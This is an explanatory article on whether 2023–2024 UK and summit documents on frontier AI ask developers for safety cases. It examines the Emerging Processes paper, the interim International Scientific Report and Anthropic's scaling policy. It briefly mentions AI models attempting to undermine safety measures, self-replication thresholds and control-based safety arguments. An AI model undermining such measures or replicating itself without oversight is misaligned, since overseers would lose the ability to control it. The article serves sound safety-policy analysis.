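# Safety cases in government and summit documents on frontier AI, 2023 and 2024

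## What is a safety case, and how can an official text ask for one?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies that run nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write them, mostly because regulators will not let them build or operate without one. Since about 2024, a growing number of researchers have proposed that developers of frontier AI write them too. Frontier AI means highly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time.

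The proposal gained support just as governments were producing their first documents on frontier AI. The UK hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and held a second summit with the Republic of Korea in Seoul in May 2024. Officials, scientists and companies wrote a number of texts around these meetings about how developers should handle severe risks. Searching those texts for the phrase "safety case" only partly shows whether the drafters asked for one, because they could request most of what a safety case contains without using the term. They could also describe safety cases at length without asking anyone to write one.

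### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case by four parts: an objective (the system must be safe enough), an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and the scope within which all this holds. The definition comes from a 2007 document of the UK Ministry of Defence, and the ministry requires safety cases for all the equipment it acquires. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on what safety engineering can offer frontier AI, uses slightly more demanding wording and says the case has to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

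Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree with a single claim at the top. Buhl and colleagues insist that this claim be about an outcome. Their example for a frontier model is that its chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. Showing that the design follows a standard (a product claim) or that the company tested it with the best available methods (a process claim) does not yet amount to claiming that the system is safe enough.

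Nobody can test a claim like that directly, so the developer breaks it into sub-claims. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer claims that the model could not cause catastrophic harm even if it attempted to (an "inability argument"). The developer then supports this by claiming, for each dangerous capability, that the model falls short of some red line.

The argument is the reasoning for why the sub-claims, if they all hold, are enough to support the claim above them. It is probably the easiest part to leave out, because a friendly reader supplies it without noticing. The evidence sits below the sub-claims. In the same sketch, it includes an evaluation report, a report from outside testers, the results of consulting experts on where the red lines should lie, and a forecast of how much better the model might get after release.

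The developer also has to state the context of use, because the argument holds only there. UK nuclear practice is strict about this. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) states that an analysis of a robot's behaviour is not sufficient if it leaves out the specific task and location. A general-purpose chatbot has no single task or location, so the developer has to describe its context more broadly, by stating who can reach the model, by what route, and with which safeguards running. Buhl and colleagues add an expiry condition to their sketch. The developer allows for a certain amount of improvement after release, and somebody has to write a new case once the model exceeds that allowance.

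A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. A clean record so far does not count as a safety case without an argument for why it will stay clean.

### Where the practice comes from

According to *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019), the idea of a safety case began after the nuclear accident at Windscale in the late 1950s, which pushed the British government towards new safety regulations. (A safety case is an assurance case about safety.) Buhl and colleagues put the general shift to safety cases later, after accidents in energy, petrochemicals and transport between the 1960s and the 1980s. In those industries, assurance had meant following specific design rules, and the complaint was that a company could follow every rule without ever asking whether its plant as a whole was safe.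 The two accounts are compatible if the nuclear industry moved first.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain, and its guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, explains how the duty works now. Condition 23 of a site licence requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Conditions 14 and 15 require arrangements for producing the cases and reviewing them periodically. The licensee owns the case and remains legally responsible for it even where contractors did much of the work. The licensee must show that risks are within legal limits and "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means that it must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

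ONR does not prescribe a format, but it wants a "trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence", in the words of its earlier guide, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). At the design stage the safety case is largely a statement of intent, and by the time the plant operates it needs fully developed arguments and evidence.

Offshore oil came to safety cases more abruptly. On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump that was under maintenance and that nobody had mechanically isolated. The explosions and fires killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in 1990 and recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and regulations made this a legal duty in 1992. Safety cases are supposed to cover how parts interact as well as the parts themselves, because a sound pump and a routine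 maintenance job can be deadly in combination. Cullen later chaired the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, and ONR still quotes his remark from that inquiry that such regimes ought to get people to "think as actively as they can to reduce risks."

Buhl and colleagues report that in the nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries, a regulator must approve the safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate. Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), count six UK industries that use safety cases, and the US Food and Drug Administration strongly recommends that manufacturers submit one for any new infusion pump. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, and some critics hold that they mainly produce false confidence.

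### What a safety case is not

AI companies already produce several things that look like safety cases from a distance, and the official texts mention these far more often.

A risk assessment is the closest document to a safety case. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a research review that the Bletchley summit commissioned, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Assessing a risk means estimating both, and "high" and "we cannot tell" are valid results. The writer of a safety case, however, has to argue that the risk is low enough for a specific use. The supporting material normally includes a risk assessment.

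A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. One example is red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A model card is the document in which a developer publishes such results when it releases a model. Both supply evidence, but the reader usually has to work out what the evidence proves. According to Buhl and colleagues, a collection of information relevant to a decision is a safety case only if somebody explains why the information gives enough assurance.

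For the texts of 2023 and 2024, the most important distinction is between a safety case and a safety framework. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from all its frontier models, while a safety case applies to one system. A company can therefore have an excellent framework and still have an unsafe system.

A safety case can work together with a developer's safety framework. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute (a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), describes the safety case as a way to test one system against the conditions in its developer's framework. The developer has to show that it kept to its framework and also justify the framework itself, for example by explaining why a model that stays under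 the company's capability thresholds poses an acceptable risk. Justifying a framework is demanding, and current frameworks do not make it easy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' frameworks, found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to determine whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

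### A worked example: the chatbot and the fraudster

Suppose a company runs a public chatbot and worries about invoice fraud, where a criminal poses as a supplier and asks a business to pay into a new bank account. The company claims that the chatbot will give usable help with this fraud in no more than 1% of users' attempts to get it. As evidence, it hires testers who make 600 adversarial attempts, all of which fail.

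Zero successes in 600 attempts doesn't prove that the success rate is zero, but it does let us estimate an upper bound. If each attempt has probability *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 600 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^600. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/600), or about 0.005, so the 95% upper bound is about 0.5% per attempt. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. The bound is half of the 1% in the claim, but there is more to check before accepting the claim.

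The 0.5% is a fact about the testers' attempts, though, and the claim is about users. To get from one to the other the company needs several more claims, and each needs support of its own:

- The attempts were independent. If the testers really had 20 ideas and reworded each one 30 times, the evidence is closer to 20 attempts than to 600, and the bound rises to about 14%.
- The testers tried at least as hard, and as cleverly, as real fraudsters will. The interim report is blunt about this: red teaming shows whether a model can produce some output, and leaves open how far it will do so in real use and how harmful that would be.
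- The people or programs that scored the attempts recognised a success when they saw one. If they missed half of them, the bound doubles to 1% and the whole margin is gone.
- The system under test was the one that the public gets, with the same model, instructions and filters, and the company will repeat the tests when any of these changes.
- One attempt is the right unit. A fraudster who fails can try again. At 0.5% per attempt, 100 independent tries succeed at least once with a probability of about 39%. And if users make a million such attempts a month, the same bound allows about 5,000 successes.
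- A rate of 1% is acceptable in the first place, given what one success costs a victim and how easily a criminal could get the same help elsewhere.

The last of these is not a statistical question, and more testing will not answer it. The others are partly empirical, so a company could collect evidence on them. It could report only "0 of 600" in a model card, but in a safety case it has to write out each of these steps and either support it or admit that it is an assumption.

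### The five-feature test

Comparing official texts requires a fixed checklist. The one below is this reference's own, and it has no official standing. It combines the definition in Buhl and colleagues with the one in the interim report, which puts more weight on who has to prove what to whom. A text asks for a safety case, in substance, if it asks for:

1. A safety claim about one system. The developer states that a particular model or product, in a stated context of use, is safe enough.
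2. An explicit argument. The developer explains why the evidence adds up to the claim.
3. Evidence, such as test results, analyses or records of use.
4. The burden of proof on the developer. It has to show that the system is safe, and nobody else has to show that it is dangerous.
5. A reviewer who can refuse. Somebody reads the case critically and has the power to stop the system from going ahead.

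A reader can look for a safety case's claim, argument and evidence in the document itself, but the burden of proof and the reviewer depend on the regime around it. The same document could be a licence application in one country and a voluntary blog post in another, and a bad argument would have consequences only in the first.

Some choices in this test are debatable. In the interim report, the regulator sets the maximum level of risk, as nuclear regulators do when they require operators to keep the estimated chance of a release of radioactivity beyond the plant below one in a million. The test leaves this out because Buhl and colleagues also count cases that a company writes for its own decisions, where no regulator has set a level. For the same reason, the reviewer need not be a regulator. Buhl and colleagues allow an internal team to approve the case before it goes to the company's leadership.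 The interim report describes review by a regulator or a suitable third party. That is a much stronger check, so it is worth noting which kind of reviewer a text provides for.

Under this test, an official text either names safety cases, asks for some of the same content without using the name, or does neither.

A text can name safety cases without asking anyone to write one. The interim report mentions them in a single paragraph, but it was summarising research and had no power to require anything. A text can also ask for some of what a safety case contains, to varying degrees. Almost any sensible document about AI safety asks for some evidence, so it would be a stretch to say that a government has asked for a safety case if it only tells companies to publish their test results. If it also tells them to explain why the remaining risk of a given model is acceptable, it has asked for a claim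 and an argument, even if it doesn't use those terms. The explicit argument is therefore the feature to look for, since few other kinds of safety document need one.

### The three central texts

- 27 October 2023: the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The government published it days before the Bletchley summit, as an overview of nine processes that companies might include in their safety policies. It bound nobody. The government described it as a "potential menu" and warned against reading it as policy that companies had to enact.
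- 17 May 2024: the interim International Scientific Report. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chaired it, an international group of experts wrote it, and the UK AI Safety Institute hosted its secretariat. The UK government (2024) published it and gives the date. It had scientific weight and no legal force, and a disclaimer in the official edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), makes clear that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it.
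- 21 May 2024: the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The two governments announced the commitments and 16 companies made them, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI and Zhipu.ai. The commitments were voluntary. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France.

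## What did the UK's October 2023 paper ask AI companies to justify?

*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which the UK government published on 27 October 2023, describes nine processes divided into 42 practices, most with several more specific suggestions. Six of the processes cover things that many leading companies had already promised to do in July 2023, such as testing their models and protecting them from theft. The paper adds responsible capability scaling (deciding in advance which precautions a model needs as its capabilities grow), the prevention of misuse, and controls on training data.

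The paper made none of these practices compulsory. The UK government left companies to work out which processes applied to them, and conceded that some of the measures might turn out to be infeasible or undesirable. The paper's wording is therefore a little misleading, because it phrases most of the practices as commands ("Prepare to pause training runs").

The paper does not use the phrase "safety case" or "assurance case". The closest it comes to describing something like a safety case is in a passage about a model that doesn't exist yet.

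### Before training

Under model reporting, the government wanted developers to send "relevant government authorities" high-level details of certain frontier models before training them, and to "justify why the training run does not impose unacceptable risk". It did not specify which models this covered.

The paper then lists seven things that a developer could include. Most are descriptive, such as the computing power for the training run, the training data and the tests planned for later. But the list also includes evidence from scaling small models that the full run does not pose unacceptably high risks, and an "overall safety assessment" in which the developer justifies "why and how" the run is safe enough to carry out.

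To produce scaling evidence, a developer trains several small models of the same design, tests each one, and estimates from the trend what the large one will be able to do. Suppose a company trains three models with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the planned computing power, and they score 2%, 4% and 8% on a test of skill at writing malicious software. If the score keeps doubling with each tenfold increase in computing power, the full model will score 16%. The company decided beforehand that anything above 30% would be too dangerous, so the run looks acceptable.

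The trend is only evidence, and the overall assessment has to explain why that evidence is good enough. The score might quadruple on the last step instead of doubling, in which case the full model will score 32% and cross the 30% limit. The test might also miss skills that a real criminal would need, and somebody has to justify setting the limit at 30% rather than 10%. The paper recognises at least the first of these problems, warning in several places that nobody can predict capabilities reliably. It also suggests auditing the training data before a run, since there is no model behaviour to observe yet.

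This is the only place in the paper where the government wanted a developer to explain why the risk from a particular model is acceptable. Most of the other justifications it mentions would come from users. For example, it suggested that a company might reduce access for customers who repeatedly trigger its content filters "without reasonable justification".

The justification covers only the training run, though. According to the paper, a run can be dangerous in itself because the finished model might leak, be stolen, or cause harm while the company uses it internally. A company could therefore justify the run by describing strong security and a short list of staff with access, without showing anything about what happens when ten million people can use the model.

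The seven items are also optional, since the paper says the information "could include" them. But the instruction to justify the run comes before the list, so a company that left out the overall assessment would still have to give its reasons in some form.

During training, the developer is supposed to update the authorities about significant changes to the model or its risks. The updates could include the results of model evaluations and whether any dangerous capabilities that appeared were expected. The pre-training list includes the dangerous capabilities that the developer predicts, so an official could compare those predictions with the results. If a developer's predictions were repeatedly wrong, officials would have good reason to distrust its next justification.

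### At the point of deployment

For deployment, the paper asks developers to "share" rather than "justify" details of the model, the risks it might pose and the steps taken to reduce them. Governments can have the full version, and the public gets an edited one, for example in a model card.

The paper lists 14 items for this stage, twice as many as for training, and some are demanding. A developer could report how much time and access its evaluators had, how independent they were, and what limitations it expects in the evaluations. It could also describe the model's capabilities and risks before and after safeguards, and how effective it expects each safeguard to be. An engineer could build most of a safety case from this material.

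None of the 14 items calls for a conclusion, though. The closest is "holistic assessments" of how robust, interpretable and controllable the model is. A company could satisfy that item by reporting that its model is hard to interpret and only moderately controllable, without saying whether it should release the model or why.

This is close to the reverse of nuclear practice, where the safety case becomes fuller as the plant gets closer to operating. In the UK paper, the developer gives its reasons at the stage when it has the least evidence. Later, when it has the most evidence, it hands that over without reasons. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which may be an accident of compiling ideas from companies, academics and civil society.

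### Thresholds, residual risk and "as low as reasonably practicable"

The contrast between "justify" and "share" comes from the section on model reporting. The section on responsible capability scaling weakens that contrast because it uses many terms from safety engineering and applies them to deployment as well as training.

The paper begins with risk thresholds and uses the term in two ways. In the summary, a threshold limits how much risk a company will accept. In the detailed text, it is a risk assessment result that triggers particular precautions. A company that reaches the first kind of threshold has to stop, but one that reaches the second may continue after adding safeguards. The rest of the paper's discussion mostly uses the second meaning, with a pause if the promised safeguards aren't ready.

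The paper asked companies to tie thresholds to specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. An outsider could then check the company's conclusion, at least in principle. The paper also recommended looking at expert forecasts and unexpected findings, since any fixed set of tests was unlikely to catch every risk. It suggested setting thresholds low on purpose, to leave a margin in case a model passes one before anybody notices.

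Once a threshold has triggered safeguards, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* says the company should assess the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. This step is included because the safeguards the company chose in advance may not be enough. To decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, the company may use risk acceptance criteria, such as accepting a risk only when it has reduced it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable".

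British nuclear operators must also keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", but they face legal limits on risk as well. Without such limits, a company that had adopted every reasonably practicable safeguard could go ahead even if a serious risk remained. In the UK paper, the only possible limits were the thresholds companies set for themselves. The government encouraged companies to consult outsiders, including officials, when setting them, but left the final choice to the companies.

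The paper also distinguished between continued training, small-scale deployment such as internal use, large-scale deployment such as public release, extensions such as giving the model internet access, and irreversible deployment such as publishing the model for anyone to download. It recommended that companies fit safeguards to each stage and try small or reversible deployments before large or irreversible ones. A safety case has to state this kind of context.

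A company that followed all of this before a release would have to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. That judgment is effectively a safety claim about one system, so training and deployment differ less than the two lists suggest.

The section doesn't require a company to explain why its residual risk is acceptable. Acceptance criteria "may be used", so they are optional, and a company that chooses one doesn't have to write down why the residual risk meets it. Before deployment, the government would learn that the company had carried out the safeguards and the residual risk assessment. Even if the company also sent the assessment, it could report a level of risk without arguing that the level is low enough. The list for deployment mentions the "procedures" of the company's risk assessments, not their reasoning.

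### Who could refuse?

Under the paper's scaling process, a company informs governments when a model meets a threshold, and again before deployment. Regular updates would let officials judge whether the company manages risk adequately and "make recommendations to address gaps". The paper gives no authority the power to approve a training run or a release, or to demand a better justification.

There were also few institutions ready to receive a justification. The paper acknowledged that governments were still considering which institutions should receive such information, and that the "relevant government authorities" might still be under development. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the AI Safety Institute only the day before the paper was published.

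The paper provides for a different kind of outside check. Independent evaluators would test models, ideally before release and with access to versions that lack safeguards. Other mechanisms would give outsiders more confidence that a company was carrying out its scaling policy as intended. Even if an auditor confirmed that a company had followed its policy, the model could still be dangerous because the policy was too weak.

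The paper suggests that a company's board might sign off its scaling policy and that named individuals might be accountable for key decisions. Such a person could in theory have the power to block a release, which would make them a kind of internal reviewer, but the paper leaves that decision to the company.

The table applies the five-feature test to the two stages. The deployment entries take the scaling section into account, because deployment would score lower on the list of shared information alone.

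| Feature | Before training | At deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Safety claim about one system | Yes, but only that the run is low-risk enough to carry out | Partly, through the residual risk assessment |
| Explicit argument | Yes: the developer justifies "why and how" | No |
| Evidence | Yes, including results from smaller models | Yes, in much more detail |
| Burden of proof on the developer | Yes in the wording, with no consequence for a poor justification | Partly: the developer discloses risks without having to show that release is safe |
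| Reviewer who can refuse | No | No |

Some of these entries are debatable. The pre-training passage arguably doesn't ask for a claim about a system in a context of use, because nobody is using the system yet. Deployment might deserve more credit for the burden of proof, since a company that pauses until its safeguards are ready is treating its model as unsafe until shown otherwise. The entry for argument at deployment is the least debatable.

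### What the companies published

In September 2023, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to set out their safety policies. Their answers appeared on the same day as the paper. The government press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* named six companies (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta), and the government's page of answers also listed Inflection. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, called this transparency "a first step towards providing assurance".

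As the government later summarised it, the request was much less detailed than the paper. The government said it had wanted companies to outline their policies in nine areas, and it described each area in a sentence. The sentence on model reporting mentions government visibility and well-informed users but does not mention justifying a training run. Anthropic had also sent its answers three weeks before the paper came out, in a letter dated 5 October, according to *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*. The government did show companies the paper before publication, so they may have seen the longer version in time to revise their answers. Still, it had asked for policies, which cover all of a company's models, so an argument about a single model would have been a surprising reply.

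Anthropic came closest to offering a safety case. Its answer on the first of the nine areas, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, does not use the term, but it describes a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in which higher levels need "increasingly strict demonstrations of safety". It says that the company's current model, Claude, "appear[s]" to be at the second level.

Anthropic (2023) had explained that placement in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September. A model belongs at ASL-2 if it shows early signs of dangerous capabilities but does not yet pose a risk of catastrophe, for instance because its information on weapons is too unreliable to use or is available through a search engine. Based on its red teaming, Anthropic estimated that Claude 2 fitted this description. It had also tested a similar model for biological risks and, with the non-profit Alignment Research Center,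 for the ability to act autonomously. Both tests put that model below the next level.

Anthropic makes a claim about Claude 2, gives evidence for it, and provides a definition that connects the two. It does this in about a paragraph and leaves several steps to the reader. Some of the evidence comes from a similar model, and Anthropic did not explain why those results apply to Claude 2. Later in the same document, it acknowledged that it is "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models", which makes a claim about what a model cannot do harder to support.

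Anthropic argued more carefully for its testing schedule. It measures progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that would have been needed to reach the same ability without better training techniques. It tests for the next level after every fourfold increase, and aims for the tests to trigger while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that barely avoids triggering them can therefore grow fourfold before the next round and still have only two thirds of the dangerous amount. Because the argument is explicit, critics can see that it fails if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly rather than in step with compute, or if the testers don't draw out everything the model can do.

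The policy also had the kind of threshold that the government wanted several observers to be able to check. Anthropic listed five sample tasks to test whether a model could replicate itself without human help. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries, and it crosses the threshold if it passes at least half the tasks, meaning three of the five. Two observers with the same logs would probably agree on the result, but luck affects whether a model crosses the threshold. A model with a 10% chance of success on each try will pass any one task about 65% of the time, since 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65. If the tries are independent, it will pass three or more tasks, and so cross the threshold, about 77% of the time.

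Anthropic promised to forecast a new model's capabilities before each training run. These forecasts might have become the justification that the UK paper describes, but they were internal and meant to inform executives and the board, and Anthropic said that they were not hard commitments.

The closest match to the term "safety case" is in Anthropic's plans for models it had not yet built. For ASL-4, Anthropic sketched a requirement for enough scientific progress to make an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. External audits would support this and the other measures. The requirement includes a claim, a burden of proof on the developer and some outside checking. Anthropic presented it as an early guess and wrote in the same policy that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was generally not possible at the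 time.

The other companies had less to offer on this point because none had published a scaling policy. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI gave a new team the job of developing one. Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy, and Google DeepMind was still preparing its own approach. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such policies by the end of 2025, including all six named in the press release. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, grew out of the group that had advised Anthropic on its policy.

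### How outsiders marked the answers

Within days, 15 researchers had scored six of the companies (all but Inflection) against the paper. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues gave a company two points for each of the 42 practices if it met the practice, one if it might have, and none if it did not. At least two people checked every score.

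| Company | Score | A main weakness, according to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Misread the questions on training data as being about user data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | No scaling policy yet |
| Microsoft | 75% | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | No scaling policy yet |
| Amazon | 58% | Little on reporting, with no commitment to outside audits |
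| Meta | 48% | Security of models and prevention of misuse |

The scores measure how far each company's answer covered the government's topics, and they give very little information about justification. The instruction to justify a training run is part of one of the 42 practices, on sharing information about specific models, so a company that ignored it would have lost at most two of the 84 points. Security accounts for eight practices and 16 points. The reviewers found that none of the companies did particularly well on sharing information with governments, the part of the paper that covers justification, but they didn't report whether any company had said it would justify a run.

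They also treated the paper as a list of "best practice", although the government's press release said that safety best practices for frontier AI had not yet been established. There is also reason to discount Anthropic's lead a little. Its policy drew on the scaling framework that the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team was developing, and the government thanked the same centre for its contributions to the paper, so Anthropic had an advantage when companies were marked against it.

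In *Responsible Scaling* (March 2024), Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues compared Anthropic's policy more closely with the UK paper's detailed suggestions on responsible capability scaling, focusing on those they considered essential. They praised the commitment to pause and called the policy a commendable first step, but found that its thresholds weren't verifiable enough and that it barely mentioned telling governments about risks. They also thought outside verification should begin at ASL-3 instead of ASL-4.

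Anderson-Samways and colleagues' criticism of the thresholds is the most useful part for anyone who wants a safety case, because it concerns the case's main claim. Under Anthropic's tentative ASL-4 threshold for misuse, AI-assisted attacks would have to become about as serious a danger as all other sources of risk. The researchers put the existing risk of a catastrophic biological event at perhaps one in a hundred per year. In the survey they used, the highest risk that other industries and countries tolerate for accidents with 1,000 or more deaths ranges from one in ten thousand to one in ten billion per year. On these figures, a model could add a hundred times the risk that the most tolerant of those standards allows before it reached ASL-4.

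They admitted that their numbers were very tentative, and estimates of rare catastrophes are unreliable in any case. Whatever the numbers, the baseline for a relative threshold changes, and different studies will estimate it differently, so a company can pick the estimate that suits it. An absolute figure, such as the one in ten million per year that Buhl and colleagues use in an example safety claim, at least gives a reviewer something fixed to test.

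Other critics focused less on how well companies had answered than on who would check the answers. In *Figuring on Biggering*, a commentary from the week of the summit, Stilgoe complained that proposals for responsible capability scaling could not be trusted to deliver an honest assessment of the risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks nobody can currently build smarter-than-human AI at an acceptable level of risk, made a similar objection to the government's request in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). Nate Soares, who wrote the piece, considered most of the nine areas reasonable but found independent risk assessments "glaringly missing". He wanted a panel of independent actuaries to estimate how much risk each company was creating, as part of deciding whether it should be allowed to continue. Such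 a panel would fill the empty bottom row of the table above.

Soares also considered something close to a safety case, a rule that companies must demonstrate, to a demanding standard, that they understand how their models work before scaling up. He mostly dismissed it because he doubted that a regulator could run such a scheme and worried that it might get in the way of the complete halt he preferred. The worry about a halt will only persuade people who already want one, but the doubt about regulators is harder to set aside, because a reviewer who can't tell a good demonstration from a bad one has no sound basis for refusing either.

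## What did the interim International Scientific Report say about safety cases?

The interim International Scientific Report, written by a group of independent scientists, came out less than seven months after the UK paper. In a paragraph on page 71 that uses the phrase "safety case", it also points out that reviewers would need technical expertise.

### What kind of report it was

Bengio had about six months after the Bletchley summit to produce the interim report. In its press release, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* (2024), the UK Government presented the report as background for the following week's Seoul summit.

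Seventy-five people contributed to the interim report, including a writing group of 16 led by Daniel Privitera and a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. They had full discretion over the content. Bengio excluded input from private companies to avoid conflicts of interest. The companies that would have to write safety cases for AI therefore had no say in how this edition covered the subject.

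The experts also limited themselves to the evidence, so they did not discuss policy interventions and left the choice of policy to policymakers. A duty to write safety cases is a policy, or at least needs one, so the topic fits a little awkwardly in a chapter on technical methods. The experts got around this by describing what developers do in other industries and what would follow if AI developers did the same, without ever writing that AI developers should produce safety cases.

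### The definition and the burden of proof

The interim International Scientific Report discusses safety cases in a paragraph of about 180 words. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, in which the developer identifies hazards, models risk scenarios and evaluates its safeguards. This is close to the engineering definitions, but it doesn't tie the argument to a context of use.

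Leaving the context out of the definition matters more for AI than for most products, because a model that is safe enough as a bank's internal assistant may not be safe enough for anyone to download. A developer following the interim report's definition could leave out which of these two uses it was arguing about. Clymer and colleagues, whose *Safety Cases* the interim report cites, want a developer to start with the context by defining everything it intends to deploy (models, other software and staff) and the decision it is asking for. The developer then lists the unacceptable outcomes and justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model. After that, it breaks the system into parts and argues that they are unlikely to cause any of those outcomes, either individually or together.

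The paragraph is clearer about the burden of proof than anything in the UK's October paper. The developer has to demonstrate that its product does not exceed the maximum level of risk set by a regulator. Under the five-feature test, this requirement and the definition supply a claim about one system, an explicit argument, evidence and a burden on the developer. The writers introduce a reviewer later, but they don't say what happens when a case fails.

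### Do other industries really require safety cases?

The interim report supports this part with the claim that developers in aviation, medical devices and defence software have to make safety cases. It cites four works for this, none of which is a regulator's own rule.

Reference 686 is an engineering paper, Kelly's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2004). Reference 687 is *Safe before sale* (2023), in which Stein and Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, draw lessons for AI from the US Food and Drug Administration. Reference 688 is a comparison of risk management standards by Raz and Hillson (2005). It is an odd source for a claim about what developers must prove to a regulator, since such standards generally cover how an organisation handles its risks. Reference 689 is the paper by Clymer and colleagues, whose evidence is about six UK industries.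 They took that count from a 2016 review titled *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, which suggests that people in healthcare were still debating the idea.

Defence is the best supported of the three examples, at least in Britain, where the Ministry of Defence requires safety cases. The claim about medical devices is too broad, since the FDA has recommended safety cases for infusion pumps but does not require them for every device. A regulator can also put the burden of proof on a manufacturer without asking for a safety case, for example by demanding trial results, and the interim report does not distinguish the two.

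Aviation is a mixed example. Clymer and colleagues themselves use it to illustrate a "hard standard", a fixed requirement that leaves little to argue about. In their example, an aircraft's navigation system must estimate the aircraft's position to within ten nautical miles, at a specified reliability. A manufacturer can meet that requirement without arguing that the whole aircraft is safe.

Nuclear power, offshore oil and rail would have been better examples. The weak examples make safety cases look more universal than they are, and a minister preparing for Seoul could not have known that from the paragraph. They don't undermine the idea of safety cases itself.

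### Who could set the threshold?

The interim report also assumes that a regulator has set a maximum level of risk, but explains that this would be hard to do for AI. Methods for quantifying the risks of general-purpose AI are "very nascent", and some harms, such as bias and misinformation, may not be suited to numerical estimates at all. A company can't show that a risk is below one in a million if nobody can estimate that risk to within a factor of a thousand.

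A regulator could still set limits in words. Clymer and colleagues point to the risk matrix of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, which has five levels of likelihood and five of severity and marks some combinations as unacceptable. This avoids false precision, but someone has to argue that a given AI catastrophe belongs in the "extremely improbable" row.

Two paragraphs after the one on safety cases, the interim report describes thresholds based on capabilities instead of risks, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to set. It adds that more work is needed to find out whether keeping to such thresholds keeps risk acceptable. A company would do that work in a safety case, but the report doesn't connect the two ideas.

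Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to take specific measures to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if the model could survive and replicate on the internet. Clymer and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind this rule as an argument that a model is probably safe if it cannot replicate by itself, or if its weights are secure and its actions are well enough monitored. Written out, the argument is easy to criticize. For instance, a model that can't replicate might still help a user make a weapon, so the argument needs at least one more premise. Without the reasoning, a reader of the policy sees only a threshold and a list of security measures.

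The interim report says that even a poor numerical estimate of risk can expose the assumptions behind a decision and help people judge whether other decision rules, such as capability thresholds, are appropriate.

### Slow or rapid progress

The interim report argues that safety cases would be easier to make for less capable systems, because such systems often pose less risk. It concludes that safety cases are "robust to scenarios of both slow and rapid progress" in AI development. This is the boldest claim in the paragraph, and the report cites no source for it.

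The report's discussion of safety cases makes most sense as an argument about regulation. Experts in 2024 disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and a regulator writing detailed rules has to assume one of these. The report also warns that a rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect. Requiring developers to justify each system avoids having to predict the pace of progress. Developers write short, inexpensive cases for weak models if progress is slow, and the same duty becomes more demanding if progress is rapid, without anyone having to rewrite it.

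That much seems right, but it only shows that the duty keeps pace with the technology. Developers also have to be able to fulfil it. Clymer and colleagues sort the available arguments into four kinds, and compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond:

- Inability: the robber is an infant, so the diamond is safe wherever it is.
- Control: the robber could steal the diamond, but is in jail.
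- Trustworthiness: the robber is free and able to steal it, but does not steal.
- Deference: the head of a security service, whose judgment is reliable, says that the diamond is secure. For AI, the adviser would be another AI system.

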